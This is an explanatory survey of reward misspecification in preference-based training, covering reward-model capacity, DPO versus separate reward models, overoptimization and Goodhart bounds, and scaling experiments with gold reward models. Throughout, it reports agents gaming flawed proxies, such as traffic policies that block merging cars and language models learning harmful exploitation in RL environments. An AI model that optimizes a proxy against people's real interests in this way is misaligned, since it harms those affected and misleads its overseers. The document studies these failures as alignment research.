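Without realizability, the bounds gain a term that does not shrink with more data. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the total regret of an agent that learns from rewards over T episodes. One part of the bound depends on the statistical difficulty of the problem, and the other is proportional to T × ζ², where ζ measures how far the truth lies outside the model class. Averaged over the T episodes, this second part stays proportional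 to ζ² however long training lasts. When ζ is zero, it disappears and the bound matches the realizable one. The paper leaves preference feedback to future work.

An upper bound limits the loss but does not prove that any loss occurs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound for policies learned from a fixed data set. For a family of problems with a limit on how poorly the data may cover the relevant responses, no method can avoid either the approximation term or the statistical term in the worst case. The error can be smaller on individual problems, as it was in the harmless cases in the previous section.

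For reward modelling from comparisons, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give a bound whose parts are easy to read. With rewards linear in d features and n comparisons, the trained policy's loss is at most about

C × √(d/n) + 2ε,

plus a term for the KL penalty. C reflects how well the comparisons cover the features, and ε is the largest error that the linear approximation makes on any response. More comparisons shrink only the first part.

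In the example of the two medicines, the additive predictor with the smallest worst-case error is wrong by 0.75 on every outcome, which would give a bound of 2ε = 1.5. But the agent trained on the first data set loses 2, even with unlimited data. The bound covers this case only if ε is the largest error of the predictor that the fit converges to, which is 2.75. A class can contain a tolerable approximation that the training data never lead to, and an estimate of ε based on the best function in the class would then be too low.

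### Reward modelling compared with direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate predictor because it computes each response's score from the policy itself, as τ × log(new probability / starting probability). This formula comes from inverting the exact solution of the usual training objective. Training adjusts the policy until these scores fit the comparisons.

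A reward predictor's lack of capacity cannot cause error in a method that has no separate predictor, and Nika and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO. The constant 2ε is replaced by a term proportional to τ, the strength of the KL penalty, whenever that term is smaller. If τ is reduced in proportion to 1/√n as the data grow, the term vanishes in the limit. However, DPO's estimation error is proportional to 1/(τn), so a smaller τ increases it. The result also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the penalized objective, so the policy must have the capacity that the reward predictor lacks.

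Shi and colleagues drop that assumption and compare the methods with unlimited data and perfect training. Which one wins depends on where the capacity is missing. The two medicines reproduce their four cases. Let the reward predictor be either complete, with the interaction weight, or additive. Let the policy be either free, with its own probability for each of the four treatments, or independent, deciding on A and on B separately. An independent policy's implicit scores are always additive, because the logarithm of a product of probabilities is a sum. The starting policy gives each medicine to half the patients, independently of the other, and supplies the responses for the comparisons, so all four cases are equally common. With τ = 0.1, the trained policies reach these average utilities, where 1 is the best possible:

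| Reward predictor | Policy | Separate reward predictor | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Free | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete | Independent | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Additive | Free | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Additive | Independent | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An independent policy can earn a reward of 1 by always giving A and never B. Training with a complete reward predictor finds this policy because it scores each candidate policy correctly. DPO instead fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The closest additive fit has negative weights on both medicines, so DPO produces a policy that treats almost nobody. Shi and colleagues prove that training a policy against a separate, complete reward predictor always yields the best policy in the class, and that DPO can do strictly worse. Drawing fresh comparisons from the current policy does not always remove this disadvantage.

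When both classes fall short in the same way, as in the last row, the two methods give equal results on fixed data. Fresh comparisons can then help DPO in some problems by changing which errors are avoided in fitting. When both classes fall short but one is larger than the other, either method can perform better.

For language models, Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder function to learn than the reward predictor. The reward predictor scores a finished response, while the policy chooses one token at a time, so the policy's implicit scores must reflect, at every token, how the starting model would probably continue and how good the result would be. A reward predictor can therefore be large enough for its task when a policy of the same size is too small.

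They also find that estimation error differs when both classes contain the truth. In a two-token task, the reward depends on only k of d features. A fitting method that permits only k non-zero weights reduces the reward predictor's error to the order of k·log(d)/n. The error of DPO's implicit reward stays on the order of at least d/n, because the starting model's probabilities mix the features together. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, then ignoring constants, the first figure is about a third of the second. So the amount of data a model needs depends on how it must express the preferences as well as on its size.

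Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness model's scores as the true reward. Training with a separate reward did better than DPO when the reward was the harmlessness model itself and half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the policy was unrestricted and the reward predictor could adjust only its last block and output layer. Both results agree with the theory, but the second does not isolate the effect of capacity. The restricted predictor was trained on a data set's safety labels, so limited data and differences between those labels and the harmlessness model's scores could also have made it less accurate.

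In another test, which held the data constant, Gopalan and colleagues modified DPO by giving each training response an extra adjustable number, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 39.3% after the modified version. The gap was smaller when the training questions came from MMLU-Pro, with 46.6% for ordinary DPO and 52.0% for the modified version. These results are consistent with a lack of capacity limiting ordinary DPO, but the extra numbers might also have helped by absorbing mistakes in the preference labels.

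### A limited policy with a perfect reward

Too little capacity in the policy can cause problems even when the reward is exact. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute without sampling. A model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match and 0 otherwise. Nine of the sequences are valid, and the starting model produces a valid one about 35% of the time.

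The ideal result keeps all nine valid sequences in their original proportions and drops the rest. A policy with enough capacity approaches this result as the KL penalty weakens. Dymetman instead trains a bigram policy, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It chooses the third token without access to the first, so it cannot represent the ideal result.

With τ = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the sequences it can produce by copying the previous token. With τ = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. In both cases, the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 get almost no probability, although they make up about half of the ideal distribution. More data would not change this, because the calculation already uses the exact reward of every sequence.

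Nearly every output is valid, so the reward is not reduced, but the policy loses variety. Dymetman finds bigram policies that are much closer to the ideal distribution, but the one that best covers the nine valid sequences produces a valid output only 39% of the time. Whether this policy is better depends on how much variety matters.

The bigram restriction explains only part of the collapse. If a bigram policy is always valid, each middle token can occur with only one first token, so the policy can produce at most three different sequences. This explains the loss of six sequences but not the fall from three to one. A bigram policy can keep 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions, earn full reward and stay closer to the starting model than a policy that produces only 000. The training objective therefore favours keeping all three, but gradient ascent failed to find that solution. Dymetman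 observes the same kind of failure in a policy without the bigram restriction, which collapsed under a weak penalty when training began from the starting model. Beginning from a policy already trained under a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

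## How much does the agent lose by optimizing a flawed predictor?

An agent trained on a flawed predictor can lose far more than the predictor's average error, because training moves the agent towards outcomes that the predictor overrates.

### The two medicines under optimization

Training with a KL penalty reweights each outcome by e^(score/τ), which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) calls exponential tilting. We can apply this reweighting to the two medicines, writing b for 1/τ. At b = 0 the agent keeps its starting policy, and a higher b means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

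Suppose the starting policy matches the first data set, in which 1% of patients get both medicines. The additive predictor scores "neither" at 0.083, a single medicine at 0.917 and "both" at 1.75, while their true utilities are 0, 1 and −1. The table's last column shows results for the complete predictor, which has the interaction weight.

| b | Neither | One medicine | Both | Average additive score | Average true utility | True utility with the complete predictor |
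|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 66% | 1% | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 17% | 80% | 3% | 0.795 | 0.771 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 8% | 85% | 7% | 0.907 | 0.783 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 1% | 69% | 29% | 1.152 | 0.399 | 0.991 |
| 8 | under 1% | 8% | 92% | 1.685 | −0.845 | 1.000 |

The additive score keeps rising as b increases, but the true utility peaks at 0.79 near b = 1.6, drops below its starting level at about b = 3.1 and turns negative at about b = 5. The stage after the peak, where the predicted reward still rises while the true reward falls, is called overoptimization. It happens here even with unlimited ratings that are correct on average.

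At first, raising b mostly moves patients from no treatment to a single medicine, which is a real improvement. But each increase of b by 1 also multiplies the ratio of "both" to single medicines by e^(5/6), or about 2.3. "Both" starts out 66 times rarer than a single medicine, so this growth does little damage until b has risen by several units.

At b = 0, the predicted score and the true utility rise at exactly the same rate, 0.165 per unit of b, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predicted scores on the training data. A developer who checked the agent after a little training would find patients benefiting almost as much as predicted, and so would see no warning of a problem.

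The same predictor has a mean squared error of 0.0825 on the training data and about 7.0 on the treatments the agent chooses at b = 8, because "both" has gone from 1% of the cases to 92%. In general, the mean squared error can grow by a factor of at most the largest ratio of an outcome's new frequency to its old one, which is 92 here. *Pointwise or Pairwise* notes that the same kind of amplification appears in older analyses of reinforcement learning from fixed data sets.

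Average utility also rises and then falls under best-of-N sampling. The agent gives both medicines whenever "both" appears among its N draws from the starting distribution, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. Average utility peaks at 0.91 with four draws, falls below its starting level with 20, and reaches −0.27 with 100.

How much an error matters depends on where it falls in the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxy rewards that reverse the order of either the best outputs or the worst ones but rank the rest correctly. When the proxy was wrong about the best outputs, results looked acceptable after light optimization and collapsed after heavier optimization. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks high-quality outputs accurately.

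That conclusion holds only if the predictor keeps the worst outcomes at the bottom of its ranking, as the proxies in the comparison did. The additive predictor correctly scores A alone and B alone above "neither", but its one large error does harm because it puts the worst outcome at the top.

### Independent noise and systematic error

Not every error leads to a fall in true utility. Suppose that a score equals the true reward plus random noise that has no connection with it, and that both follow normal distributions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the expected true reward of an output with a given score:

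average true reward + (score − average score) × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)).

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An output that scores 3 points above average then has an expected true reward 2.4 points above average. With a noise variance of 1, the expected gain is 1.5 points, and with a noise variance of 4, it is 0.6 points. The noise shrinks the expected gain, but a higher score still means a higher expected true reward.

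The true reward did fall in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so this kind of noise cannot fully explain the result. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the predictor failing on outputs unlike its training data, and suggests one can also view this as a failure to depend on relevant features.

Exponential tilting shows why independent noise is much less harmful. The factor e^(b × (truth + noise)) splits into e^(b × truth) and e^(b × noise). If the noise is independent of the truth, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The agent therefore gets the same distribution of true rewards as it would with a perfect predictor at the same b.

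Suppose the complete predictor in the medicine example also gives higher scores to some packaging colours, which patients receive at random and which do not affect their health. Suppose also that its mean squared error is 0.0825, the same as the additive predictor's. The agent will learn to choose the favoured colours, but this does not harm the patients. Their average utility still follows the last column of the table and reaches 1.000 at b = 8, compared with −0.845 under the additive predictor.

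The noise still makes the policy move further from its starting point for the same benefit. When the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variances, a given gain in true reward requires twice the KL divergence it would without noise.

The additive predictor's error has a correlation of −0.58 with true utility across the training data. The error is slightly negative when the agent gives a single medicine, a choice that is good for the patient, and strongly positive when it gives both, which is bad for the patient. Because the error recurs whenever the agent gives both medicines, the agent can find this choice during training and learn to repeat it.

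Gans gives a formula that covers both kinds of error by treating the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious component. Tilting multiplies the probability of each level of true quality by the usual exponential factor and by an extra factor that depends on the spurious scores of outputs at that level. If the spurious component is independent of quality, the extra factor cancels. If low-quality outputs tend to have high spurious scores, the extra factor favours them and can outweigh the exponential factor when the KL penalty is weak.

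Selecting outputs with high scores may not improve quality, even if the noise is independent of quality, when the noise has heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and a glitch adds 100 points to the score of one output in 1,000, regardless of its quality. Keeping the top 1% by score raises average quality by about 2.4 standard deviations. Keeping the top 0.1% selects only the glitched outputs, whose average quality is no better than the population's.

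*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If true utility is unbounded, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails, true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. If the error has heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high predicted reward with no more true utility than the starting policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly finds that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether further optimization is useless or harmful.

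Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is only limited reassurance, because the favourable theorem also requires errors that are independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues write that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. The additive predictor violates it too. It produces only three different scores, so its failure is not due to heavy tails.

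### How accurate must a predictor be?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* examines how low the average error on the training data must be to rule out a bad policy. Lukas Fluri, a co-author, summarizes the paper's definitions and theorems on the forum LessWrong. The error is the average absolute difference between true and predicted reward, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For given limits on error and regret, a data distribution is safe if every predictor within the error limit leads to a policy below the regret limit.

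The favourable theorem assumes that the data give every action in every situation some positive probability. For any regret limit above zero, there is then an error limit that makes the distribution safe. For a single decision like the choice of treatment, it is enough for the error to be below

regret limit × frequency of the rarest outcome / √2.

In the medicine example, the rarest outcome has a frequency of 1%. The error must be below about 0.7% of the range of utilities to guarantee that the agent does not choose the worst outcome, which has a regret of 1. This threshold could not be much looser, because a predictor that is perfect except for overrating "both" by just over 2 points would rank it first, with an average error of 1% of the range.

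The tolerance shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. With a million outcomes, the rarest has a frequency of at most one in a million, and the tolerance is even smaller. A language model can produce far more than a million different responses.

The unfavourable theorem assumes a fixed limit on the predictor's average error, such as 1%. If a bad policy leads only to outcomes that make up less than 1% of the data, a predictor can stay within the limit and still rank that policy first. If there are 100 bad policies and no two of them share an outcome, no data distribution is safe, because the data cannot cover all of them well enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be rare in the training data, so giving it a high score would barely change the average error. Similar results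 hold for training with a KL penalty.

For a predictor that is too small, the favourable theorem may never apply. The additive predictor with the lowest average absolute error on the medicine data has a constant of 0 and a weight of 1 on each medicine. It scores three outcomes correctly and overrates "both" by 3 points, for an average error of 1.5% of the range. That is about twice the tolerance, and more ratings cannot reduce it. A larger predictor could bring its error below the tolerance with enough data. An error above the tolerance does not prove the agent will fail, but this predictor ranks "both" first.

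The unfavourable theorem is less informative about capacity, because it shows that a harmful predictor exists among all possible reward functions, and a small model can represent only some of those. This restriction might exclude the harmful functions, or it might force the fit towards one of them, as in the medicine example. Fluri points out that the analysis covers the worst case and that deep learning often does better. It is still unclear how many failures in practice come from this mechanism.

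### Rewards that leave out part of what people value

A predictor with missing features cannot respond to some things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an extreme version of this case. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The agent maximizes a fixed proxy that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

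Their main example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the best allocation gives 5 to each attribute, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.07 to each of those two and nothing to the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. It eventually drops below its starting level no matter which two attributes the proxy includes.

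If the agent's optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Even a slight reduction in such an attribute frees resources for the attributes in the proxy. Whether this ruins overall utility depends on two further conditions:

- The states that are feasible and at least as good as any given level must form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible to reach or undesirable.
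- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimization can push utility below any chosen level, no matter which attributes the proxy includes or how the agent optimizes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this general result. Diminishing returns make the condition more likely to hold, because each further gain in the proxy's attributes adds less utility while the omitted attributes continue to fall.

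They also prove that three remedies work within the model, assuming that utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex:

- If the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, and the proxy equals the true utility at those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The difficulty is that the agent must avoid affecting things that its reward does not describe.
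- People can update the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes they currently care about most. Utility then improves if the agent changes the world slowly enough between updates and reduces an omitted attribute only when this serves the proxy. The improvement can continue until the most important omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy. For an agent that may waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.
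- People can combine the two methods. The agent holds the omitted attributes fixed, and each new proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest current importance. This process converges to the best possible state.

The model describes a predictor with missing features fairly well, except that a fitted predictor can partly reflect an omitted attribute through features correlated with it. If diverse content also produced better engagement in the data, the weight on engagement would include some credit for diversity. But this credit does not protect diversity once the agent finds a way to raise engagement without it.

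The additive predictor has a different defect. It observes both medicines and lacks only their interaction. The assumption that more is always better also fails, since adding medicine B harms a patient who already takes A. We could treat freedom from the interaction as an omitted third attribute, which the agent does drive to its minimum, but the harm is still limited because the patient's utility falls no lower than −1.

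### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They compare its performance with two baselines. One is a policy chosen without information about the environment or people's preferences, such as an untrained network controlling a robot. The robot would probably fall over, which is useless but not dangerous. The other is a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward and could rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

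Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits required ≥ D / p.

Here D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. One coin's chance of heads is the safety threshold, and the other's is roughly the performance of an agent with an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, there is some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances.

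If the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary-reward figure is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If the agent also cannot attain any particular outcome with a chance above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. It needs so many because the agent may not be able to reach a given safe outcome, so the reward must also identify safe alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and an adequate plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

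To be safe, the predictor needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so it needs at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Storing that information at 16 bits per parameter would take at least 146 million parameters. A smaller predictor could not meet the requirement however many comparisons it was trained on, and a larger one could still be unsafe if it was trained on too few.

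The theorem's strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they are, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, so a predictor cannot generalize. Human preferences are more regular. A rule such as "these two medicines interact badly" covers an enormous number of outcomes with very little information.

A second theorem allows some generalization by sorting outcomes into known groups, with rewards identical within a group and independent between groups. The same bound holds using the attainability of whole groups, and the requirement can be smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that it may remain very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. How far this applies to real reward predictors depends on how much of human preference can be captured by compact rules, and the theorems don't establish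 this.

A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimization with the same exponential tilting as the medicine example. For any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of optimization lead to better results than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that some of the equally good uninformed policies may turn out better than others in the actual environment. Optimizing the additive predictor likewise helps patients when b is below about 3.1 and harms them above that. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right strength.

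### Does a more capable agent do worse?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this question. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained policies of different sizes on each. Parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The table shows whether larger policies earned less true reward and whether the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

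| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
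| Pandemic policy | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Includes a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Measures health risk instead of total cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic simulation with the speed reward, small policies learned to merge cars onto a motorway with little disruption. Policies above a certain size stopped the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway, which outnumbered the merging cars, no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys. In the pandemic simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both infections and average restrictions low but caused political damage that the proxy did not measure.

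Larger policies were not always worse. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, they flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Only one of the four proxies that gave the wrong weight to the right goals led to a fall in true reward, compared with four of the five that measured a different quantity or only part of the relevant area. The flaws in this second group are more like a predictor's missing features, but nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

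Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability. In Riverraid with the smoothness proxy, longer training eventually reduced the true reward, although larger policies had not. More precise control also reduced it in the traffic simulation, and more accurate information about infections tended to lower it slightly in the pandemic simulation.

The flawed proxies usually correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even on the trained policies' behaviour. A good correlation on early behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimize. The additive predictor's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with true utility on the medicine data, but close to −1 on the treatments the agent chooses at b = 8.

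These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The policies were small networks trained for a single task, and people wrote the proxy rewards by hand instead of fitting them to judgements. The experiments therefore show how agents of different abilities behave under a flawed reward, but not how often a learned predictor would have such flaws.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether larger policies overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested four policies, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, against a fixed language model judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest peak quality but began to decline at about training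 step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. When the judge gave only an answer, larger policies did better. A separate learned model measured quality in both cases, so the results are not direct evidence about human preferences.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that the effect of model size can change direction between tasks. Across 11 language models, larger models showed less of the harmful exploitation in an environment called Therapy Talk (rank correlation −0.84). They showed more of it in two other environments, which involved advice on actions and political questions (+0.81 and +0.72).

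*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) helps explain such differences by considering the proxy's largest overestimate among all the policies an agent can reach. A more capable agent may be able to move further from its starting policy, which can raise the upper limit on this overestimate. But the proxy may be accurate for the additional policies the agent can reach, so the actual overestimate doesn't necessarily grow.

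In the medicine example, an agent that can prescribe only one medicine per patient achieves a true utility of 1 by maximizing the additive score. If the agent can also combine medicines, maximizing the same score makes it prescribe both, and the true utility falls to −1.

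## What happens in language models when predictor size and data are varied?

We know the true utility of every outcome in the medicine example, so we can calculate exactly what the agent loses. Nobody knows the true utility of every response a language model could give, and asking people to judge enough responses at every stage of training is expensive. Researchers therefore use a large reward model, which can score any response, in place of people. They train smaller predictors to imitate it, then use its scores to measure how far an agent trained on a smaller predictor falls short.

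### A large model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10,000 for testing, and used the other 90,000 to train predictors with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each predictor's score, the proxy reward, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward of the results.

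The gold model is deliberately larger than the predictors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the size difference simulates real training, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

One prompt in the OpenAI experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a predictor of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold reward is evidently a poor measure of how well a response answers a riddle. The experiment is still valid, because it tests how well the predictors imitate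 the gold model, but it doesn't show how well they would imitate people.

A larger gold model makes misspecification likely but not certain. A large network can compute a simple function, and nobody has shown that a 3-billion-parameter predictor can't represent the 6-billion-parameter gold model's scores. Both models belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so they may share features and mistakes. The gold model also gives each response a single score, as the predictors do, so its labels never contain circular preferences, which no single score can reproduce. Gao and colleagues add that their design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people intend. The gold model may therefore be easier for a small predictor to imitate than people are, and the experiments may understate the harm of using a predictor that is too small.

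### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Taking the starting policy's gold reward as zero, they found that two formulas fit the results:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gains, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces them. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very early in training. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar change in reward, so the same d does not represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods.

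Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak. Under best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

Larger predictors have a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fits predictors of every size, so only β varies with size, falling roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The formula for the peak's position has β in an exponent, so a small change in β moves the peak a long way. If α/β is 3, for example, cutting β by 10% moves the peak 40% further out in d, to almost twice the KL divergence, and makes it 26% higher. For best-of-N, α also changes smoothly with size.

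Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β to mean that predictors gradually become more robust to responses unlike their training data. Overoptimization still occurred even with their largest predictors.

The best-of-N formula also predicted new results well. The researchers chose it from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (a KL divergence of about 6) before running the experiment with up to 60,000 samples (a KL divergence of about 10).

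### More comparisons for the same predictor

Gao and colleagues fixed the predictor at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. This effect was less regular than the effect of predictor size, and they found no simple formula linking α and β to the amount of data.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than guessing. Giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred produces a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after training on 8,000. This improvement came mainly from the new comparisons rather than the extra training steps. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times takes as many steps as going through 8,000 once, but it lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged.

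For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues tested every combination of predictor size and amount of data. Above the threshold, predictors of all sizes improved with more comparisons, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger predictors did not reach the threshold with many fewer comparisons, although the researchers report that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI.

Larger predictors gave better gold rewards overall in the OpenAI grid, whereas in the ten-medicine example the larger predictor did worse than the small one when there were few ratings. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference. A larger language model starts with a richer representation of text, so it may need fewer comparisons to learn the same preference. If so, a larger predictor has less estimation error as well as less approximation error, and we can't tell from its better results how much each error fell.

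Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. They used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, predictors of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and up to 46,000 prompts, and found similar trends for both size and data. But under best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, they had difficulty seeing any overoptimization until they reversed 25% of the labels at random. Random reversals do not change which response wins more often, so a predictor with enough capacity would average them out given enough comparisons. Part of the overoptimization in such experiments therefore probably comes from estimation error, which more data can reduce.

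### Does the same loss mean the same robustness?

Gao and colleagues proposed that two predictors with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. Their results at 1,000 samples per prompt weakly supported this. If it were true in general, developers could ignore capacity and just measure the loss.

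In the ten-medicine example, the additive predictor and the predictor with pairwise interactions have the same mean squared error at 545 ratings, 0.103, but an agent trained on the first gives both A and B, while an agent trained on the second usually does not. Nearly three-quarters of the additive predictor's error comes from the 1% of patients who take both medicines, whom it greatly overrates. The larger predictor's error is spread over many slightly wrong weights. Its training data typically include about five patients who took both medicines, which is usually enough for it to rank the combination below a single medicine.

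Later experiments also count against the idea that lower held-out loss means less overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter predictors on identical data, changing only the random seed. Best-of-N did not overoptimize the predictor with the highest held-out loss, but it did overoptimize others with lower losses. The losses were all close together, so this is a reason not to rely on small differences in loss.

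Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found a clearer reversal in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They applied the gold-reward design to creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter judge in place of people. Their smaller judges read two stories and name the better one instead of scoring each separately. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the step-250 version produced a better policy.

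All these reversals involve predictors of one size, so they do not show that too little capacity is the cause. They do show that accuracy on a fixed set of examples does not reliably predict behaviour under optimization.

### The size of the judge and the size of the policy

Raychev and colleagues also varied the size of the judge while keeping the policy at 4 billion parameters. They used the gold judge's verdicts to give the policies Elo ratings, as in chess. With judges that answer without reasoning first, the average rating of each policy's five best versions rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. The 163-point gap means that the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge would win about 72% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. Policies trained with judges that reason before answering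 gained less from a larger judge, and their rating was slightly lower with 14 billion parameters (1437) than with 8 billion (1488).

Increasing the judge's capacity can therefore help even when the judge is already larger than the policy. But all the judges were trained on the same set of about 21,800 labelled pairs, so the experiment cannot separate a lack of capacity from a lack of data. The gold judge, the smaller judges and the policies were also all Qwen3 models from Alibaba. And a high gold rating did not always mean good writing. In one run, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of the policy opened with the same line.

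Results from human data also suggest that larger predictors help. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that doubling a predictor's size improved its accuracy more than doubling its data did.

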